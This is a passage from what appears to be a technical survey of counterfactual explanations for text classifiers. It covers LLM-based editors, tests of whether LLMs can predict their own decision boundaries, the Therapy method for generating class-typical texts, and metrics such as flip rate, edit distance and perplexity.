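A language model has learned from its training data what positive reviews usually contain, so when prompted for one, it can supply warm adjectives, a recommendation and a high rating without any information about the classifier. An accurate classifier will usually label the result positive, whichever of these features it relies on. The changed label then shows that the language model and the classifier roughly agree about positive reviews, but not which feature changed the prediction. The edit may also leave out an artifact that the classifier relies on heavily.

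Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the editors depend on such prior knowledge. They trained a classifier on IMDB reviews with the labels swapped, so it labelled most favourable reviews negative and most unfavourable ones positive. Its accuracy on normally labelled test reviews was 17%. To change this classifier's label from "positive" to "negative", an editor usually has to make an unfavourable review favourable. An editor that applies the usual meaning of "negative" will instead make the review harsher, and the label will stay the same.

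The prompts included instructions for the editors to adapt to the swapped labels, but the flip rates still fell sharply. Each table cell gives the flip rate for the swapped classifier, followed by the rate for the ordinary BERT classifier.

| Method | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important words named | 16% / 86% | 28% / 94% | 38% / 97% |
| Important words named, versions checked | 38% / 97% | 46% / 100% | 54% / 99% |
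| Versions checked only | 44% / 94% | 76% / 99% | 79% / 99% |

Part of the drop may be due to the type of classifier. The swapped classifier was a logistic regression, a much simpler model than BERT, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report results for a logistic regression with normal labels. But a drop from 97% to 38% is hard to explain by the type of classifier alone.

Checking the drafts on the classifier clearly reduces the hazard. The check rejects texts that the editor, but not the classifier, gives the target label, and it raised every editor's flip rate with the swapped classifier. It can't remove the hazard, because the classifier can only accept or reject what the editor writes.

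Suppose a classifier relies on an actor's name, as in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment, and also on adjectives. Suppose also that the editor changes adjectives in almost every draft but changes the actor's name in only one draft in a hundred. Even if the loop always ran to its limit of six drafts, the chance that at least one contained a new name would be 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. The loop would usually end sooner, because the new adjectives would flip the label. A reader of the results would see hundreds of changed adjectives and almost no changed names, even if the name affected the prediction more.

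Attribution feedback could direct the editor to the name if it is already in the review. But Wang and colleagues found that editors often rephrased whole sentences instead of changing only the listed words.

### Testing the same texts on another classifier

If iFlip's edits mainly reflected what BERT relies on, they should work less well on a different classifier. We can roughly check this because Wang and colleagues tested RoBERTa classifiers on the texts that LLaMA3.3-70B had written for the BERT classifiers. The iFlip rows are for written feedback.

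| Texts and classifier | IMDB | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, on BERT | 92.4% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 53.4% |
| FIZLE, on RoBERTa | 95.6% | 34.5% | 75.9% | 82.1% |
| iFlip, on BERT | 99.6% | 90.0% | 56.6% | 68.0% |
| iFlip, on RoBERTa | 94.2% | 78.2% | 62.4% | 72.6% |

On AG News, iFlip's flip rate was 48 points higher than FIZLE's on BERT and 44 points higher on RoBERTa, which was not used in the loop, so about nine tenths of the gain carried over. This suggests that the extra rounds mainly made the edits express the target topic more strongly and did little to tailor them to BERT. The two classifiers may also share artifacts, since they learned the same task from the same dataset. An edit that flips both can therefore still reveal an artifact, but not anything specific to BERT.

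The results differ for SNLI premises, where FIZLE's texts flipped the label for 40% of pairs on BERT and 76% on RoBERTa. The texts were the same, so the gap must come from the classifiers or from how they were run. Pairs where only RoBERTa's label flipped are a good place to look for changes of meaning that BERT misses. The loop also lowered the flip rate on RoBERTa here, from 76% to 62%, which suggests that revising the texts for BERT made them less suitable for RoBERTa.

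Even with RoBERTa in the loop, iFlip with written feedback flipped only 73.0% of the SNLI premises, surprisingly a little fewer than FIZLE's 75.9%, although iFlip gets five extra attempts. One possible reason is that a first draft whose new label is neither the original nor the target still counts as a flip for FIZLE, while iFlip continues editing and may end up with the original label again.

### Language models as their own classifiers

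People also use language models as classifiers, by asking them which label a text should get. The same model can then explain its answer with a counterfactual. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, give the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. When a clinician asks what would change the prediction, the model might answer that it would have predicted a low risk if the pressure had been 110.

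A language model that writes a counterfactual for its own classification can still get it wrong. While writing, it doesn't run the changed text as a separate input, so it has to predict which label it would give.

Checking the counterfactual requires a new conversation, because the old one still contains the model's first answer and the request for a case with the other label. If asked for a label there, the model may repeat the one it was told to aim for. A new conversation contains only the changed text, as in ordinary use. Mayne and colleagues credit this point to *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025). They also report that this earlier study found that self-generated counterfactuals mostly flipped the label, but that it did not examine whether the edits were larger than necessary.

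### Measuring the smallest possible edit

Nobody can list every possible film review, so the smallest successful edit is unknown for ordinary texts. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using small tables. In one of their three datasets, a house has one of 20 sizes, 1 to 5 bedrooms, 1 to 4 bathrooms and 1 to 4 floors, which gives 1,600 possible houses. A template turned each house into a short description, and the language model classified its price as above or below $1.5 million.

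The researchers had the model's answers for all 1,600 houses, so they could look up the closest house with the other label and whether the model had given its own counterfactual that label in a separate conversation. The other two datasets were about people's income and heart disease.

They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging over the p features:

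d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

One extra bedroom is a quarter of the range from 1 to 5, so the distance averaged over four features is 0.0625. Suppose this is the smallest edit that flips the label, but the model adds two bedrooms and two floors. The distance is then (2/4 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29, and the excess distance, the part beyond the smallest successful edit, is 0.23.

Mayne and colleagues used two prompts. In the first, they asked only for a changed house that would have received the other label. In the second, they explained the distance measure and asked for the smallest change that would cross the model's decision boundary. The table gives the results for five of the seven models on house prices. Each cell contains the flip rate and the average excess distance of the edits that flipped the label.

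| Model | Any edit | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% / 0.42 | 40% / 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 0.38 | 19% / 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% / 0.37 | 18% / 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% / 0.41 | 10% / 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 78% / 0.30 | 21% / 0.03 |

When the models could make any edit they liked, they usually flipped the label but went far past the boundary. Asked for a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. That choice works for almost any threshold the model might apply, so it gives hardly any information about the actual threshold. As with film reviews, general knowledge about the label was enough to flip it.

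When prompted to make the smallest edit, the models mostly made changes that were too small to flip the label. Flip rates ranged from 10% to 67% across all seven models and three datasets. The average share of answers that were the smallest successful edit rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. The low excess distances in the last column make the results look better than they are because they leave out failed edits. A tiny edit mostly succeeds when the original house is already close to the boundary.

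Either kind of answer could mislead a clinician who relied on it. An edit that is too large makes the prediction seem harder to change than it is, while one that is too small describes a patient for whom the model would still predict high risk.

### Why the models miss the boundary

Instability in a model's answers, which could mean that no boundary exists, accounts for few of the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income dataset. Mayne and colleagues gave this model 50 versions of the income question, with random variation in its answers turned on. Of the counterfactuals that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50.

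Some models may also fail partly because they can't work with the distance measure. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, Llama 3.3 70B was right 72% of the time. But o3 was always right and DeepSeek-R1 70B almost always, and both still failed on most of the smallest edits.

Mayne and colleagues think the difficulty comes from self-prediction. They found that DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to predict its own answer to the changed case in 30 of its reasoning traces, and that it often referred to the classifier as if it were a different system. Prompting the model to propose at least five candidates and predict its own answer to each raised the flip rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and slightly increased the excess distance.

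They point out that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation. This is a plausible reason, but written reasoning may not show everything that determines a model's answer. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and although the more capable ones had no clear advantage, that doesn't settle how well much stronger models would do.

### Why film reviews look easier

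In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results. They tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families on film reviews and on a two-label version of SNLI. Each model labeled a text, wrote a counterfactual and then labeled that counterfactual.

Larger models succeeded more often. With a plain prompt, the flip rate on film reviews rose from 3% for the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model to 82% for the 70-billion-parameter one. For Qwen, it rose from 17% at 1.5 billion parameters to 94% at 72 billion. Across all settings, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

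Mayne and colleagues saw no such relation between general ability and success, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters. The newer results also changed little in that range. From the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to the one with 72 billion, the flip rate rose from 92% to 94% on film reviews and fell from 95% to 94% on SNLI. The strong effect of size comes largely from models smaller than any in the earlier study.

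The two studies also differ in what counts as a small edit. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how much of the original text remains, and conclude that the edits are mostly local. By that measure, the largest Qwen model changed about 22% of a film review, which would be roughly 50 words in a review of 230. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, changing one rating was enough to flip a review's label. Without knowing the smallest edit that would flip the label, we can't tell how much of the 22% was necessary.

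The example in their prompt shows the same difficulty. In the original review, a film is "dull, predictable" and failed to engage the audience. In the counterfactual, it is "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit replaces every criticism, although changing one or two might have been enough. The prompt includes an instruction to make minimal changes, but unlike Mayne and colleagues' prompt, it doesn't define how to measure a change or require an edit that only just crosses the boundary. The models could therefore make large edits that safely flip the label and still appear to follow the instruction.

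A 94% flip rate on film reviews is weak evidence that a language model can predict its own decisions. The model can make a review positive by replacing criticism with praise, and almost any competent classifier will agree with the result. Another language model might have flipped the label just as often with the same kind of edit. By contrast, a model needs to predict where its own answers change if it is to edit a house's details so that the price falls just above a threshold.

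Kalyvas and colleagues tried to make the edits more specific by first asking the model which words had caused its label, then telling it to change only those. They write that this made the counterfactuals less faithful, meaning that fewer of them flipped the label, but their figures are more mixed. Compared with the plain prompt, which let the model choose which words to change, the flip rate was higher in 11 of 20 settings but lower on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models, by up to 11 points.

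The same prompt usually increased the share of edits that fell inside the passages people had marked as evidence for the label. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, that share rose from 54% to 60%, while the flip rate fell from 94% to 83%. Kalyvas and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that larger models are better at finding the basis of their own decisions, but a model that had learned only what people consider positive or negative would also show a high overlap.

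If a model's edit changes too much, it can still be a starting point for undoing changes one at a time, as long as the model labels each version in a new conversation.

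## Generating typical texts of a class without a starting text

Every editor described so far needs a starting text, including a language model that edits a text to change its own classification. Sometimes no text is available. Privacy law may forbid a hospital to share the notes it used to train a classifier, and many classifiers on public websites come without data or documentation. A language model can then write new texts that the classifier assigns to a particular class. In *Honey, Tell Me What's Wrong*, Chaffin and Delaunay (2023) do this for every class and compare the results. They call the method Therapy because they compare the language model to a therapist questioning a patient.

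Therapy compares the texts generated for one class with those generated for another. The texts aren't counterfactuals, since there is no original to set beside each one. If "fine" occurs much more often in texts generated for "positive" than in texts generated for "negative", the classifier may rely on that word.

### Guiding a language model with a classifier

A language model gives each text x a probability p(x), which is high for ordinary texts. The classifier gives x a probability D(c|x) of belonging to class c. Therapy looks for texts with a high value of

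p(x) · D(c|x)

By Bayes' rule, this product is proportional to the probability of x among all texts of class c, as the classifier defines that class.

One way to find such texts is to generate many and keep those with the highest D(c|x). Another is to steer the language model as it generates text. PPLM, a method from 2020, adjusts the model's internal numbers at every step to make the class more likely, much as GYC does. But a classifier can't reliably judge an unfinished text such as "The film is not", which could become praise or criticism.

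Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak (2021), in *PPL-MCTS*, get around this with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs. Therapy uses their software. The possible texts form a tree, in which each branch adds one token to the text so far. Before adding a token, the search repeats four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the text so far, it follows the most promising branches until it reaches a continuation that it hasn't extended yet.
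2. Expansion: the language model supplies the possible next tokens and their probabilities.
3. Simulation: the language model picks one of these tokens at random, according to the probabilities, and writes on to the end of the text.
4. Backpropagation: the classifier scores the finished text, and the search credits the score to every branch on the path.

In the first step, the search takes the branch i with the highest value of

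sᵢ/nᵢ + k · pᵢ · √N / (1 + nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of times the search has tried the branch, sᵢ is the total score from those tries, pᵢ is the language model's probability for the token, N is the total number of tries across all branches at this point, and k is a constant. The first term is the branch's average score so far. The second is large for likely tokens that the search has rarely tried.

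Suppose the text so far is "The film is", the target is "positive", and k is 3. The search has tried "great" four times with an average score of 0.8, "boring" six times with an average of 0.1, and "set" not at all. Their probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The formula gives 1.18 for "great", 0.51 for "boring" and 0.95 for "set" (counting its missing average as 0), so the search tries "great" again. If the average for "great" stays at 0.8, "set" overtakes it after three more tries of "great".

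After a fixed number of rounds (50 in PPL-MCTS), the search adds one token and starts again from the longer text. PPL-MCTS adds the token it tried most often, whereas Therapy adds the one with the highest score. Chaffin and Delaunay chose the highest score for Therapy because they want the texts to be as stereotypical of the class as possible.

Chaffin and colleagues compared their search with sampling 50 complete texts and keeping the one with the highest score. On Amazon reviews, a second classifier trained on separate data gave the intended label to 97% of the search's texts and 99% of the best-of-50 texts. But the best-of-50 texts had a higher perplexity, 16.5 against 5.7. On French reviews, three readers rated the readability of the best-of-50 texts at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the search's texts. Finishing every text takes a lot of computation, but on the French reviews most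 of the gain in accuracy came from writing only five tokens ahead.

### From texts to a list of words

Therapy generates 3,000 texts for each class. It turns each text into a list of word frequencies, scaled by tf-idf so that a word counts less the more texts contain it. It then fits a logistic regression to predict which class each text was generated for. Like the invented rating classifier, the logistic regression has one weight per word, and Therapy returns these weights as its explanation.

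Comparing the classes removes words that are common only because the language model often writes them. Suppose it writes "A fine film" 60% of the time and "A dull film" 40%. The invented classifier gives "A fine film" a 0.73 probability of being positive and 0.27 of being negative. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.73 = 0.44 for the positive class and 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.16 for the negative class, a ratio of about 2.7. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 1, which is the classifier's score for that text. If the language model wrote "A fine film" 90% of the time, the ratio would be the same, because the language model's probability for the text, p(x), is in both products and cancels. The word "film" occurs in every text of both classes, so it can't separate them and gets no weight.

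The cancellation is exact only if texts appear in proportion to the product, and Therapy's search favours high scores more strongly than proportional sampling would. With only 3,000 texts per class, a word that the language model often writes near "love" can also receive some of the weight that belongs to "love".

The published word lists suggest that this happens. For positive Amazon reviews, the list begins with "great", "love" and "good", but "years", "people" and "friends" are also in the top ten. The fragment "ve", from words such as "I've", ranks high both for positive reviews and for science and technology news. "Money", "buy" and "doesn" rank high for negative reviews and for business news. Since the review and news lists come from different classifiers, some of the shared words may come from the language model. One of the "positive reviews" is actually a message thanking the members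 of a Reddit forum.

### A test with known weights

Chaffin and Delaunay tested the accuracy of the lists on classifiers whose true word weights they could look up. They trained one logistic regression on Amazon reviews and another on AG News, and did not give the methods they were testing access to the weights. They used OPT-125m as Therapy's language model, a small general-purpose model that they did not adapt to either task.

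They took the words that the classifier weighted above 1 and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the true weights and each method's weights. Like Kendall's tau, it is 1 when both orders are the same. Swapping the first two words in a list of four gives 0.8.

Chaffin and Delaunay used LIME and SHAP to explain 500 test texts each, then merged the results into one list per method. In the "own" columns, the texts came from the classifier's own dataset. In the "other" columns, the news classifier received Amazon reviews and the review classifier received news. In "free generation", a simpler version of Therapy, the language model writes without guidance and the classifier labels the texts afterwards.

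| Class | Therapy | Free generation | LIME, own | SHAP, own | LIME, other | SHAP, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Negative review | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| World | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.47 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Sports | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Business | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
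| Sci/Tech | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

When the texts come from the classifier's own dataset, SHAP is best in every class, so suitable texts are worth using when they are available. LIME beats Therapy on reviews but not on news. With texts from the other dataset, LIME and SHAP fall below Therapy in all six classes, although LIME comes within 0.01 of it on Sci/Tech. Oddly, LIME does better on Sports and Sci/Tech with Amazon reviews than with news articles.

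That oddity may be due to chance. Judging by the p-values printed with the correlations, Chaffin and Delaunay apparently scored LIME and SHAP on 50 words each, and Therapy on roughly 110 to 370, depending on the class. A correlation over 50 words has a standard error of about 0.15. Because the number of words also differs between methods, small gaps between the columns mean little.

Two further tests gave similar results. Chaffin and Delaunay counted how many of the classifier's top words each method found, and SHAP with its own texts again did better than Therapy. With texts from the other dataset, LIME and SHAP soon stopped finding new words, since they can only highlight words that appear in the texts. Chaffin and Delaunay also replaced each method's top words in 1,000 texts with top words from another class. On reviews, Therapy's words changed the label about as often as those of LIME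 and SHAP (own texts), but on news they changed it clearly less often.

Product reviews are an extreme case of unsuitable data for a news classifier. A developer without the original articles could probably find other news articles, and LIME or SHAP might then do much better than in the last two columns.

The test also suits Therapy because the classifier under study and the model that Therapy fits to its texts are both logistic regressions over words. A word list can therefore describe this classifier completely, but even a perfect list would not fully describe a neural network.

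### How much comes from the language model

On Amazon reviews, free generation reaches the same correlations as Therapy's tree search, 0.49 for the positive class and 0.31 for the negative. Chaffin and Delaunay's explanation is that a language model rarely mixes praise and criticism in one text, so its free texts already fall into two clear groups. News topics overlap more, and guidance helps to separate them, but on AG News it raises the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.05 for three of the classes. The gain is large only for Sci/Tech, where the correlation rises from 0.12 to 0.30.

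The gain also depends on how the search picks each token. When Chaffin and Delaunay chose the token that the search had tried most often, as PPL-MCTS does, the correlations for World, Sports and Business fell below those of free generation.

Free generation also beats LIME and SHAP run on the other dataset's texts in every class except Sci/Tech. Most of Therapy's advantage over them therefore seems to come from having a language model write varied texts, and much less from guiding it. In free generation, the classifier labels the texts but doesn't influence what they contain.

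At 50 rounds per token, the search runs the classifier about 5,000 times for a text of 100 tokens, or 30 million times for 3,000 such texts in each of two classes. Free generation needs one run per text, or 6,000 for the same number of texts. Chaffin and Delaunay write that Therapy needs little computing because its correlations level off after a modest number of texts, but that holds only if each run takes very little computing. It makes sense to try free generation first and add the search for classes that rarely appear.

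### What the method can't find

A list of single words can't show order or context, so "not bad" causes the same problem for Therapy as for SHAP. Therapy can also count word pairs, which would help, but Chaffin and Delaunay left them out because the available versions of LIME and SHAP couldn't handle them. Someone can also read the generated texts and may notice a pattern in length or style.

The language model sets a harder limit on how often a feature can appear. D(c|x) can't exceed 1, so if the average probability of "positive" over free texts is 0.5, multiplying by D(c|x) can at most double a feature's frequency. If an actor's name appears in one of 10,000 free texts, we would expect it at most 0.6 times in 3,000 positive texts, however strongly the classifier relies on it. For a class with an average probability of 0.01, guidance can make a feature up to 100 times as common. The real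 search gives more weight to high scores and may exceed these limits, but it still chooses among tokens to which the language model assigns high probability.

If a feature doesn't turn up, either the classifier ignores it or the language model doesn't write it. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) faced the same ambiguity with images. Their method, *BAYES-TREX*, searches for likely images that give a classifier a chosen level of confidence. It rarely found sharp images of digits that left the classifier undecided between two numbers. They then deliberately trained a second classifier to be undecided, and the same image generator produced such images for all ten pairs of digits they tried. The first search therefore found few because the first classifier was seldom undecided, not because of the generator. For text, one could, without any data, write a small classifier that gives a large weight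 to a suspicious word and check whether Therapy lists that word.

### Later methods

The closest later method for text, *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025), generates sentences without a starting text. A language model writes a sentence for each of a set of words from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, and the classifier labels the sentences. Starting from dictionary words spreads the sentences over many topics. The method needs only the classifier's labels, not its probabilities.

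The method selects sentences from each class that are typical of it and keep their label when paraphrased. A language model then generates short candidate descriptions of what these sentences have in common, and a natural language inference model checks how many of the sentences entail each description.

Du and colleagues tested five classifiers. When they generated 100 new sentences per label from the selected ones, the classifiers gave an average of 92% of them the expected label. This is evidence that the selected sentences are stable, which is partly why the method selected them, but not that the descriptions are right. For an emotion classifier, the descriptions were good, such as "joy, cheerfulness". For a spam filter, the descriptions were "brightness, cleanliness" for ordinary messages and "irrationality, trustlessness" for spam. "Brightness" also described the harmless prompts in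 a classifier for attacks on chatbots, and "irrationality" described toxic comments. As with Therapy's lists, the repetition may come from the generator. Du and colleagues also had to add a collection of harmful sentences, because the language model rarely wrote any.

They applied the method to an undocumented classifier from the website Hugging Face and inferred that its two labels mean negative and positive sentiment. The example sentences support this, but running the classifier on a few hundred reviews with known ratings would test it more directly.

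*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses typical examples to produce a written report on an image classifier. The method searches for a description from which an image generator produces pictures of the target class. Like SIFT, it uses the Gumbel-Softmax to pass the classifier's gradients through the choice of words. A second model then uses captions of the pictures to generate the report, which describes what the classifier seems to respond to, including possible biases. Unlike a word list, a report can describe how features combine, but its claims are one model's interpretation of another and need testing.

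### When the data are confidential

Generated texts can still reveal confidential training data. In *Text Revealer*, Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar (2022) describe an attack in which GPT-2 writes texts of the same kind as the training data, and feedback from the classifier steers it towards the private originals. They report that this reconstructs private training texts accurately. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, describes the results more cautiously as templates typical of a label, not exact inputs. In *Deconstructing Classifiers*, Elmahdy and Salem (2023) planted text in the training data and recovered it by using the classifier to narrow down candidates from the language model it was built on.

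Therapy with a general language model is a much weaker probe than either attack because it doesn't target particular training texts. But if a classifier of patient notes relies on a doctor's surname, a successful search would list that surname. Whoever holds the confidential data should therefore read the word list and the generated texts before sharing them.

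## Scoring a counterfactual

A study that runs several editors on the same texts has to choose among the edits or report how good they are. Most studies rely on a few averages: how often the label flips, how much of the text changes, and how natural the result is. A set of edits can score well on any of these averages and still reveal little about the classifier.

### Counting flips

The flip rate has two definitions in common use. For N texts, write xᵢ for an original, x′ᵢ for its edited version and y′ᵢ for its target label:

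flip rate, any label = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

flip rate, target label = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With three or more labels, the two rates can differ a lot. If 60 of 100 edited texts get the target label, 20 get a third label and 20 keep the old one, the first formula gives 80% and the second gives 60%. Wang and colleagues use the first formula for iFlip, although its loop stops only when the text gets the target label.

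The second formula also counts texts that the classifier already gave the target label before editing. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, Dobiczek's 2024 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used this formula with a classifier that labels sentences from the US Federal Reserve as hawkish, dovish or neutral, with a reported accuracy of 71%. If the target always differed from the true label and the errors were spread evenly over the two wrong labels, the classifier had already given about one sentence in seven the target label. Leaving those sentences out of the count avoids this problem.

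Neither formula shows how close a failed edit came. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added the probability change to their benchmark, CEval:

probability change = p(y′ | x′) − p(y′ | x)

For the invented rating classifier, changing "3/10" to "8/10" in "A dull film 3/10" raises p(positive) by 0.68, from 0.05 to 0.73. Changing "dull" to "fine" instead still raises it by 0.22, although the label doesn't flip.

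### Measuring the size of an edit

The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of words that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the original makes texts of different lengths comparable:

edit distance = (insertions + deletions + replacements) / (number of words in x)

The edit from "3/10" to "8/10" flips the label and changes 1 of 4 words, so its distance is 0.25. Changing the adjective as well raises the distance to 0.5. These values depend on the unit of counting. If a tokenizer splits the rating into "3", "/" and "10", the first edit changes 1 of 6 tokens, and its distance is 0.17. The same edit changes 1 of 16 characters, which gives a distance of 0.06.

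Edit distance takes no account of meaning, so inserting "not" costs the same as inserting "very". Sentence-embedding similarity tries to correct for this. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers e(x), and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity = e(x) · e(x′) / (|e(x)| |e(x′)|)

A paraphrase that changes every word can still have a similarity score close to 1, so a high score doesn't show that an edit was small. Low similarity is also ambiguous when the labels are news topics, because changing an article's topic necessarily makes it less similar to the original. Part of the drop in similarity for iFlip's news articles is therefore unavoidable.

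The choice of encoder also matters. Dobiczek measured the distance between texts in the classifier's own last layer. Of three editors, the one that reached the target label most often had the largest average distance, although it changed the least text. The differences were small, but the result makes sense. A classifier's last layer mostly encodes the information needed to choose a label, so an edit that flips the label will usually cause a large change there.

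### How an average can mislead

An editor can raise its flip rate by rewriting more of the text. With the largest editor and all three kinds of feedback, Wang and colleagues flipped 97.5% of the labels on news articles, but average similarity to the original text was only 0.46. A single prompt flipped less than half as many, with a similarity of 0.71.

Averaging edit distance over successful flips alone can also make an editor look worse for flipping harder texts. Suppose editor A flips 40 easy texts out of 100 and changes 10% of the words in each. Editor B makes equally small edits to the same 40 texts and also flips the 60 hard ones by changing 30% of the words. B's average is 22%, which looks worse than A's 10%, although B did at least as well on every text. Both CEval and *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* report distance only for successful edits. A fairer comparison uses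 only the texts that both editors flipped, or gives the share of all texts that each editor flipped while changing at most 10%, 20% or 30% of the words.

### Perplexity and masked-word loss

Most studies measure fluency by perplexity. A language model gives each word wᵢ a probability based on the words before it, and for a text of n words

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Suppose the probabilities of four words are 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05. Their product is 0.00025, and the perplexity is (1/0.00025)^(1/4) = 7.95. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely words at each position.

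If an edit replaced the last word with a word of probability 0.0005, the perplexity would rise to 25.1. In a 230-word review, the same replacement would raise it by only 2%, ignoring its effect on later words. One nonsensical word in a long text hardly affects the score.

Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it, so figures from different scoring models aren't comparable. Nguyen and colleagues note in CEval that models may give lower perplexity to text written by other models. In their results, GPT-2 gave Llama 2's edits of film reviews an average perplexity of 41, against 47 for edits by human experts.

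The fluency score for MiCE uses a ratio instead. The scoring model masks one word at a time and predicts it from the words on both sides:

masked loss(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | all other words of x)

fluency ratio = masked loss(x′) / masked loss(x)

Dividing by the original's loss adjusts for originals that were hard to predict, such as reviews full of film titles. But a ratio below 1 means only that the edited text is easier to predict than the original, which isn't necessarily an improvement.

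### Diversity

One text can have several counterfactuals, and a varied set may reveal more than one feature that affects the prediction. CEval measures diversity as the average edit distance between pairs of counterfactuals for the same text, divided by the length of the original:

diversity = average over pairs j < k of [Levenshtein distance(x′ⱼ, x′ₖ) / (number of words in x)]

For "A dull film 3/10", three texts that the invented classifier labels positive are "A dull film 8/10", "A fine film 8/10" and "A fine film". The pairs differ by 1, 1 and 2 words, so diversity is (4/3)/4 = 0.33. The variety is useful here because the third text shows that a positive adjective is enough once the bad rating is gone. But swapping irrelevant names would raise the score just as well.

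Other studies use "diversity" for different quantities. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* compares the encodings of the generated texts with each other. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) calculates BLEU-4, a measure of shared word sequences, between each generated text and the input. This measures distance from the input, so an editor that produced the same text ten times would score well if that text was very different from the input.

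### The CEval benchmark

Earlier researchers tested their editors on different datasets with different measures, so Nguyen and colleagues ran four methods under the same conditions: MiCE, GBDA, CREST and Llama 2. They used the same BERT classifiers, IMDB reviews and SNLI pairs as for the human edits. GBDA is an adversarial attack that uses the classifier's gradients and includes terms for fluency and similarity. CREST has no access to the classifier under study. It trains a separate network to choose which words to mask and uses T5 to fill the gaps. They gave Llama 2 one worked example in the prompt.

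The table gives the IMDB result first and the SNLI result second. Text quality is the average of four scores, each from 1 to 5, that the language model Mistral-7B assigned for grammar, cohesiveness, likability and fluency. Distances cover only successful edits.

| Source of the edits | Flip rate | Probability change | Edit distance | Perplexity | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 99% / 85% | 0.91 / 0.65 | 0.20 / 0.47 | 62 / 160 | 3.84 / 3.96 |
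| GBDA | 97% / 94% | 0.96 / 0.86 | 0.25 / 0.47 | 85 / 143 | 3.38 / 3.01 |
| CREST | 71% / 39% | 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.33 / 0.32 | 44 / 61 | 3.32 / 3.61 |
| Llama 2 | 66% / 34% | 0.65 / 0.27 | 0.23 / 0.58 | 41 / 54 | 4.02 / 4.25 |
| Crowdworkers | 81% / 75% | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.16 / 0.41 | 56 / 72 | 4.09 / 4.15 |
| Experts | 84% / – | 0.83 / – | 0.14 / – | 47 / – | 4.02 / – |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall. The two methods with access to the classifier flipped the most labels, more than human editors did, but their texts were less natural. Llama 2 wrote better text but flipped fewer labels. McAleese and Keane found the same trade-off with other methods.

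In the same table, CREST's perplexity on IMDB was almost as low as Llama 2's, but its text quality was the lowest of all, so the two measures of naturalness can conflict sharply. On SNLI, CREST flipped slightly more labels than Llama 2, but its average probability change was much smaller. One likely reason is that many of its flips went to the third label, which would raise the flip rate without raising the target's probability.

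An edit can also flip the label and still leave the text close to the decision boundary. MiCE flipped more reviews than GBDA but changed the probability less on average, and it was the only method that left many texts close to the boundary.

Crowdworkers and experts made similar edits, and Llama 2's texts were the closest to theirs. GBDA and CREST differed strongly from all the others and from each other. Because the methods produce different edits, Nguyen and colleagues recommend using several to study a classifier. Their benchmark used only one classifier per dataset. A full run took about ten days on one graphics processor.

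Since then, the trade-off has become much smaller. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues checked several of Llama 3.1's versions of a sentence on the classifier. The flip rates came within one point of MiCE's on both datasets, with smaller edits and lower perplexity. With ten worked examples in the prompt instead of one, the flip rate on SNLI rose to 87%.

These scores don't show that the edits explain the classifier better. On an ordinary classifier, none of the standard measures would have revealed the weakness that appeared when the labels were swapped.

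### Ratings by people

Dobiczek compared automatic scores with human ratings for three editors on the Federal Reserve sentences. The first was RELITC, the relative of MiCE that fills the easiest gaps first. The second, PPLM, uses a classifier to steer GPT-2. The third, Polyjuice, is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of sentences and their counterfactuals, and it produced its variations without a target label.

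Native English speakers rated the fluency of 300 edited sentences from 1 to 5, with five ratings per sentence. Nine employees of three central banks rated 15 edited sentences for fluency and for plausibility, meaning how well the edit fits real statements and the target label.

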